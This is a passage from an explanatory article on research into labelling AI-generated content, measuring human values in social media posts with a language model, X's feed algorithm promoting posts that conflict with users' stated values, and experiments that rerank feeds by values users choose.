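The wording of labels matters too. In *How should AI-generated content be labeled?*, written for MIT Sloan, Eastwood reports that Epstein, Cathy Fang, Antonio Arechar and Rand surveyed more than 5,100 people in the United States, Mexico, Brazil, India and China. The researchers gave each person one of nine terms and asked whether it applied to each of 20 kinds of content. People most consistently connected "AI generated", "generated with an AI tool" and "AI manipulated" with content made using AI, whether or not it was misleading. They connected "deepfake" and "manipulated" with misleading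 content, however it was made. "Edited", "synthetic" and "not real" didn't clearly convey either meaning. Translation is another difficulty, since Chinese participants took "artificial" to mean made by a human.

### Do labels have side effects?

One objection is that an "AI-generated" label may make people doubt content that is true. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, found evidence of this in experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Participants did not take "AI-generated" to mean "false", but the label made them less likely to believe or share headlines, including true ones and ones that humans had written. Labelling a headline "false" had about three times the effect. Participants seemed to assume that AI had produced the whole story on its own.

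Attitudes toward people who post AI-generated content may differ by country. According to *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Americans in the survey by Epstein and his coauthors said they would feel negatively about such people, while Mexicans and Brazilians said they would feel positively.

Another objection is that labelling some posts may lead people to assume the rest are genuine, which Wittenberg and colleagues call a possible "implied authenticity effect". In response to both objections, they recommend matching the label to its purpose, with neutral wording for AI-made content in general and warnings for content that misleads. They also note that unlabelled posts are a particular problem when platforms can't verify genuine ones. This advice is sensible, but it doesn't remove the first objection, because even a neutral label can reduce trust.

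The same team, with Gabrielle Péloquin-Skulski, tested labels in two survey experiments with 7,579 Americans in *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein et al., 2025). They showed each person one post with an AI-made image that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as misleading. One post claimed that Joe Biden had converted to Buddhism. Every label reduced belief. In the first experiment, "AI-Generated" lowered it by 0.14 standard deviations and "Manipulated" by 0.27. In the second, a label that said the image was AI-generated and could mislead people lowered it by 0.34.

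The "AI-Generated" label had no significant effect on whether people said they would share, like or comment on the post. Epstein's work on accuracy prompts had found a similar gap between what people believe and what they share. A label that describes how an image was made may therefore inform people without slowing the spread of a fake. The team called all the effects modest and expected them to be smaller in a real feed, where people may overlook a label. Every image tested was misleading, so the experiments can't show how much labels harm trust in accurate AI-made pictures.

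In April 2025, *Implied Authenticity Effect?* by Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan tested the objection about unlabelled posts. They showed 877 Instagram users in Germany 12 posts, half with real news photographs and half with AI-made or AI-altered images. In two of the three groups, half of the AI images carried a label. The labels "AI-generated" and "Misleading" lowered people's belief that the event had happened by 0.27 and 0.28 standard deviations. The effects may be similar partly because the text under "Misleading" also said that AI had generated the image.

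People who had seen labels rated unlabelled images as slightly more authentic, by about 0.06 standard deviations. This implied authenticity effect seems to be real, but it was only about a fifth as large as the direct effect of a label. It was clearest for real photographs, where more trust is a good thing, and was not statistically significant for unlabelled AI images, but the study was too small to establish that the effect differed between the two. Even a small effect could matter on a platform that leaves most AI-made posts unlabelled.

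Labeling content as AI-generated may be less effective against arguments than against fake pictures. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing*, describes an experiment in which more than 1,500 Americans read AI-written messages about public policies. The messages moved people's views by almost 10 percentage points on average. Telling readers that AI had written the messages did not change this effect, even though most believed the label.

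## What did the Stanford fellowship lead to?

At Stanford, Epstein turned from accuracy prompts and labels, which help people judge the posts they see, to the algorithms that select those posts. The best-known result is an August 2026 study, which found that X tends to promote posts that conflict with what its users say they value. Epstein also worked on a method that lets people rank their feeds by values. Both projects needed a list of values and a way to detect them in posts.

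### Measuring values in posts

The list comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory of basic human values describes broad motivations that guide people across many situations. Schwartz looked for values that people in every society would recognise. The first version of the theory, from 1992, had 10 values and drew on a survey of 9,140 students and teachers in 20 countries. The current version has 19, in four groups:

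| Group | Values |
|---|---|
| Openness to change | Independent thought, independent action, stimulation, hedonism |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement, dominance, resources, face (reputation) |
| Conservation | Personal security, societal security, tradition, rule conformity, interpersonal conformity, humility |
| Self-transcendence | Caring, dependability, universal concern, preservation of nature, tolerance |

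Schwartz arranges the values in a circle. Neighbouring values, such as tradition and rule conformity, reflect similar motives, while values on opposite sides, such as achievement and caring, tend to conflict. "Conservation" here means keeping order and custom. It is not the same as conservative politics, and it does not include protecting nature, which belongs to self-transcendence.

In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025) tested how well a language model can find these values in posts. The model rates how strongly a post expresses each value, from 0 (not at all) to 6 (strongly). For comparison, 1,079 Americans each rated 30 posts from a pool of 5,211 that had appeared in real users' feeds on X.

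People often disagreed. Everyone who rated a post about invisible disabilities thought it expressed universal concern and not tradition, but only some also read it as a strong reminder to be humble about judging others. The team measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two people put the values in the same order, 0 if their orders are unrelated and −1 if their orders are reversed. The average between two people was only 0.201. This somewhat understates their agreement, because most ratings are 0 and small differences among the rest can change the order a lot.

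Without extra training, the ratings from OpenAI's GPT-4o agreed with people's even less (0.165). The team then trained it further on the average ratings of 600 posts that people had mostly agreed about, which raised agreement to 0.294. They also asked each rater 25 questions about how strongly particular posts expressed particular values, and used the answers to adjust the model's ratings to that person, which raised agreement to 0.334.

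The adjusted model therefore predicts a person's reading of a post more accurately than another person's reading does, but it is still often wrong about a single post. The study of X used this method, so its averages over many posts are more reliable than its label for any one post.

### The study of X's feed

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues studied 715 American users of X in September and October 2024. The team used quotas to match the sample to the population on ethnicity, gender and party. Participants reported their values in a survey and installed a browser extension that recorded their "Following" feed, which contains posts from accounts they follow, and their "For You" feed, which contains posts the algorithm selects.

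The researchers estimated, for each value, whether expressing it made a post from a followed account more or less likely to reach the "For You" feed. They could do this without access to X's internal systems, which makes the method useful for outside audits. The analysis leaves out the feed's posts from accounts the user doesn't follow.

X gave the largest boost to posts about following rules, keeping society safe and upholding tradition. It also boosted posts expressing openness to change. It held back posts about caring for others and being dependable, and to a lesser extent posts about concern for all people and for nature. Posts expressing self-enhancement were also held back.

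The team then compared these results with each user's survey answers. The accounts people followed matched their stated values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.302 and no difference between the parties. The values the algorithm promoted had a correlation of −0.150 with users' stated values. This is value misalignment, a mismatch between the values a user states and the values in the posts an algorithm promotes to that user.

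The negative correlation is weak, and it describes how the algorithm changes the mix of posts from followed accounts. A "For You" feed could therefore conflict less with a user's values than the figure suggests, or even match them overall. The values participants believed the algorithm promoted had a slightly positive correlation with their own, at 0.031 for Democrats and 0.162 for Republicans.

The parties differed more clearly in what the algorithm actually promoted. The table gives the average correlation between users' stated values and the values in each set of posts:

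| Posts | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Promoted by the algorithm | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| Promoted by the algorithm, replication study | −0.199 | 0.037 |
| Liked by the user | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Reposted by the user | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Replied to by the user | −0.070 | 0.056 |

The replication confirmed the gap between the parties, but the result for Republicans changed from slightly negative to slightly positive. So there is good evidence that X promoted posts that conflicted with Democrats' values, but little evidence that it did the same to Republicans. Three of the researchers wrote in The Conversation, in an article that Stuff republished, that promoted content was "more than four times more misaligned" for Democrats, but that ratio means little because the Republican figure is so close to zero.

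### Why might the feed conflict with users' values?

The researchers' explanation starts from replies. They recorded what participants did on X in the 24 hours after the extension captured their feeds. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, but they went to posts that matched users' values less well than the posts they liked or reposted. The proposed feedback loop works like this:

1. A user sees a post that conflicts with their values and replies to argue with it.
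2. The algorithm counts the reply as a sign of interest and learns to expect more replies to similar posts.
3. Because an expected reply counts for much more than an expected like, those posts move up the feed.
4. The user sees more of them, argues again, and gives the algorithm more of the same evidence.

The team observed that users reply to less well-matched posts and that the algorithm promotes poorly matched ones. In the code Twitter published in 2023, a reply counts up to 27 times as much as a like, but that weight may have changed before the team collected its data in autumn 2024.

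The link between these facts is an inference. Nobody altered the feeds to test whether people who replied less would get fewer conflicting posts, and the recorded replies came after the feeds they are supposed to explain. The study also examined the posts people replied to, not whether the replies were angry, so a friendly answer to a joke could count as misaligned if the joke expressed a value the user ranks low.

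The data on replies are also limited. The engagement analysis covered 1,023 people, a larger group than the main sample, but only 149 of them liked, reposted or replied to posts with value labels, 961 times in total. If 6.8% of those were replies, the finding depends on about 65 replies, divided between the parties. Epstein and colleagues say the mechanism still needs a causal test with more data.

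A simpler explanation might account for much of the result. If X promoted posts about rules and tradition to everyone, the feed would conflict most with the values of people who care least about those things, whether or not they ever replied to anything. The study offers some support for this, because posts popular across the platform expressed values closer to those of Republicans. In a separate 2026 experiment in *Nature* on X and political opinion, Gauthier and colleagues also found that the algorithm amplifies conservative content. Both explanations could be true, since popular posts that annoy Democrats would also give them more to argue with.

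Epstein told 404 Media that the partisan gap might exist because Democrats and Republicans encounter different content or react differently to what they see, but added, "I don't want to speculate too much" (*X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, 2026).

Other accounts were less careful. The article in The Conversation called the weight on replies "the smoking gun" and said the evidence indicated that Democrats' objections caused the gap. It also said the team had inferred users' values from their posts, when they came from the survey. Stanford HAI reported that people engage more with content they disagree with, but likes and reposts, which are far more common than replies, mostly went to posts that matched users' values. Petrova's *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values* (2026) more accurately describes the loop as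 something the researchers propose.

The commentary *Don't Feed It* called the main finding obvious. Epstein partly agreed, telling 404 Media that it was "maybe not the most surprising headline ever" and that the team had therefore looked for the reason. Less obviously, most of what people do on X fits their values. If the explanation is right, a platform could improve its feed by giving replies less weight, without abandoning engagement-based ranking.

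### How did X respond?

X did not answer 404 Media's request for comment, but Nikita Bier, whom the outlet describes as X's former head of product, responded in a post on X. Bier confirmed that the algorithm had once favoured replies but said, "This is no longer true." Bier said the company knew that angry replies were causing people to see more "ragebait" (posts that provoke anger to get a reaction). The month before, Bier said, X had therefore multiplied the weight of expected replies to friends' posts by 15, which cut ragebait roughly tenfold.

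Bier's statement supports the researchers' explanation, because Bier had inside knowledge of the algorithm and named the same cause. But the quoted post gives no data, and Bier was no longer speaking for the company. If the change worked as described, the study shows how X's feed worked in 2024, which may not be how it works now.

### Do people want a feed that matches their values?

Users may like their feeds even when the content is misaligned with their values. Schwartz's survey measures what matters to people in life, but someone who cares deeply about tradition may open X for jokes or football.

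Research that asked people directly about posts has had mixed results. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli and colleagues (2025) found that Twitter users slightly preferred posts chosen by the engagement-based algorithm to those in a chronological feed. But they were less likely to prefer the algorithm's choices of political posts, which tended to be angrier and more hostile to the other side. This suggests that the conflict Epstein's team measured matters most for politics.

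*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, a paper from the 2026 CHI conference on human-computer interaction, took a more practical approach and let users choose the values they wanted to see. Farnaz Jahanbakhsh and Dora Zhao contributed equally as lead authors, and Epstein is the fifth of seven authors.

### Ranking a feed by values

The method has GPT-4o rate each post from 0 to 6 on all 19 values. The user gives each value a weight from −1 (show me less) to 1 (show me more), with 0 for no preference. The score of a post is the sum of its ratings, each multiplied by the user's weight:

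score = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w₁₉v₁₉

Here v is how strongly the post expresses a value and w is the weight the user gives that value. The program puts the highest-scoring posts first and leaves tied posts in X's order.

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues illustrate this with two posts. One, in which someone explains how they became a vice-president at Amazon, scores 6 for achievement, 5 for independent action and 0 for both caring and universal concern. The other, which announces a White House initiative on women's health research, scores 4 for caring, 5 for universal concern and 0 for both achievement and independent action.

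Suppose Ana gives caring and universal concern a weight of 1 each, achievement a weight of −0.5, and everything else 0. The health post scores 4 + 5 = 9 and the Amazon post scores 6 × −0.5 = −3, so Ana sees the health post first. Ben gives achievement a weight of 1, independent action 0.5, and caring −0.25. For him, the Amazon post scores 6 + 2.5 = 8.5 and the health post scores 4 × −0.25 = −1, so he sees the Amazon post first.

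Adding up the ratings makes the ranking easy to understand, but it can't capture a preference that depends on a combination of values, such as wanting posts about achievement only if they are also humble. It also favours posts that express many values strongly. When participants reranked their feeds, all the values became more prominent on average, as posts with little value content sank.

### Could users tell the difference?

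The first experiment, in March 2025, tested one value at a time. The 141 participants completed Schwartz's survey, and the researchers used each person's most important values to rerank posts from that person's own "For You" feed. Participants then saw two unlabelled feeds of 20 posts side by side, one in X's order and one ranked by a value, and said which contained more of that value. They were right in 76.1% of trials, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They chose correctly 89.7% of the time for caring but 47.1% of the time for interpersonal conformity, which is no better than guessing.

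In the second experiment, in July 2025, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. Depending on their group, they could adjust between one and five sliders, or all 19. They then tried to pick out the feed that used their settings. People who changed one slider were right 72.6% of the time, compared with 61.5% for those who changed more. Among those who changed more than one, the number of sliders they changed made no significant difference.

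These results show that the method does roughly what users ask, though someone who adjusts several values will often not notice the change. People were asked which feed reflected the values, not which one they would rather read, so the results don't show that they prefer the new feed.

The slider settings also suggest that people's values influenced what they wanted to see in their feeds but didn't determine it. Among the 47 participants who could adjust all 19 sliders, the average correlation between settings and survey answers was 0.39. One participant in a separate set of 13 interviews cared about nature but turned that slider down, expecting X to amplify the worst of the discussion. Another turned up the achievement slider to get more posts about AI.

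The order of the reranked feeds had almost no correlation with X's. The team compared them using Kendall's tau, which is the share of post pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 1, reversed ones score −1 and unrelated ones score about 0. The average was 0.06, so, ignoring ties, the two rankings put about 53% of pairs in the same order.

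Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that current algorithms do not reflect the values users want to see. The figure shows that ranking by values changes a feed substantially, but it can't establish their conclusion alone, since a random shuffle would also score about 0 against X's order. The comparison also covers only posts that X had already selected, and that selection may already have partly matched users' values.

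The paper also reports that pleasure and novelty were the most prominent values in X's feeds, while the later study found that X gives the largest boost to rules, security and tradition. Both findings can be true because the paper measured what appeared in feeds, while the later study measured which of the available posts the algorithm favoured. Posts about pleasure and novelty can fill a feed simply because people write so many of them.

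### Who should choose the values?

A feed that follows its user's values could become an echo chamber. Epstein told 404 Media that a feed showing people only their own values would be "a very scary and dark reality". He thinks many people would choose more variety if they stopped to consider what they wanted, but acknowledged he had no data on this.

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues reply that existing feeds already promote some values over others, and that users have no say in which. They also note that there is only weak evidence that social media causes filter bubbles. If value controls did narrow what people see, a platform could limit how far anyone can suppress a value, or promote "bridging" posts that appeal to people who otherwise disagree. A user might accept an opposing political view more readily if it were framed in terms of a value they share.

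The same technique could let a platform or government push its own values on everyone. The paper suggests that users could rerank their feeds privately on their own devices, and that outsiders could use the method to detect which values a platform promotes. Both defences are useful, but a program on the user's device can only reorder the posts that the platform sends, and an audit can't force anyone to correct the bias it exposes. *Whose Values?* adds that advertisers could use value profiles to target people with persuasive messages, and suggests mandatory disclosure and a right to opt out.

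Epstein argues publicly that users and the public should have more influence over ranking. He told 404 Media that feed algorithms have "enormous amounts of power in our lives" while people know very little about how they work, and he criticised the "technofeudalistic tendencies" of the platforms that control them. The team has built a Chrome extension that reranks feeds by users' stated values, though Epstein told Stanford HAI that it is not a cure-all. Nobody yet knows how people would use such controls over months, because participants in both ranking experiments tried them for only one session.
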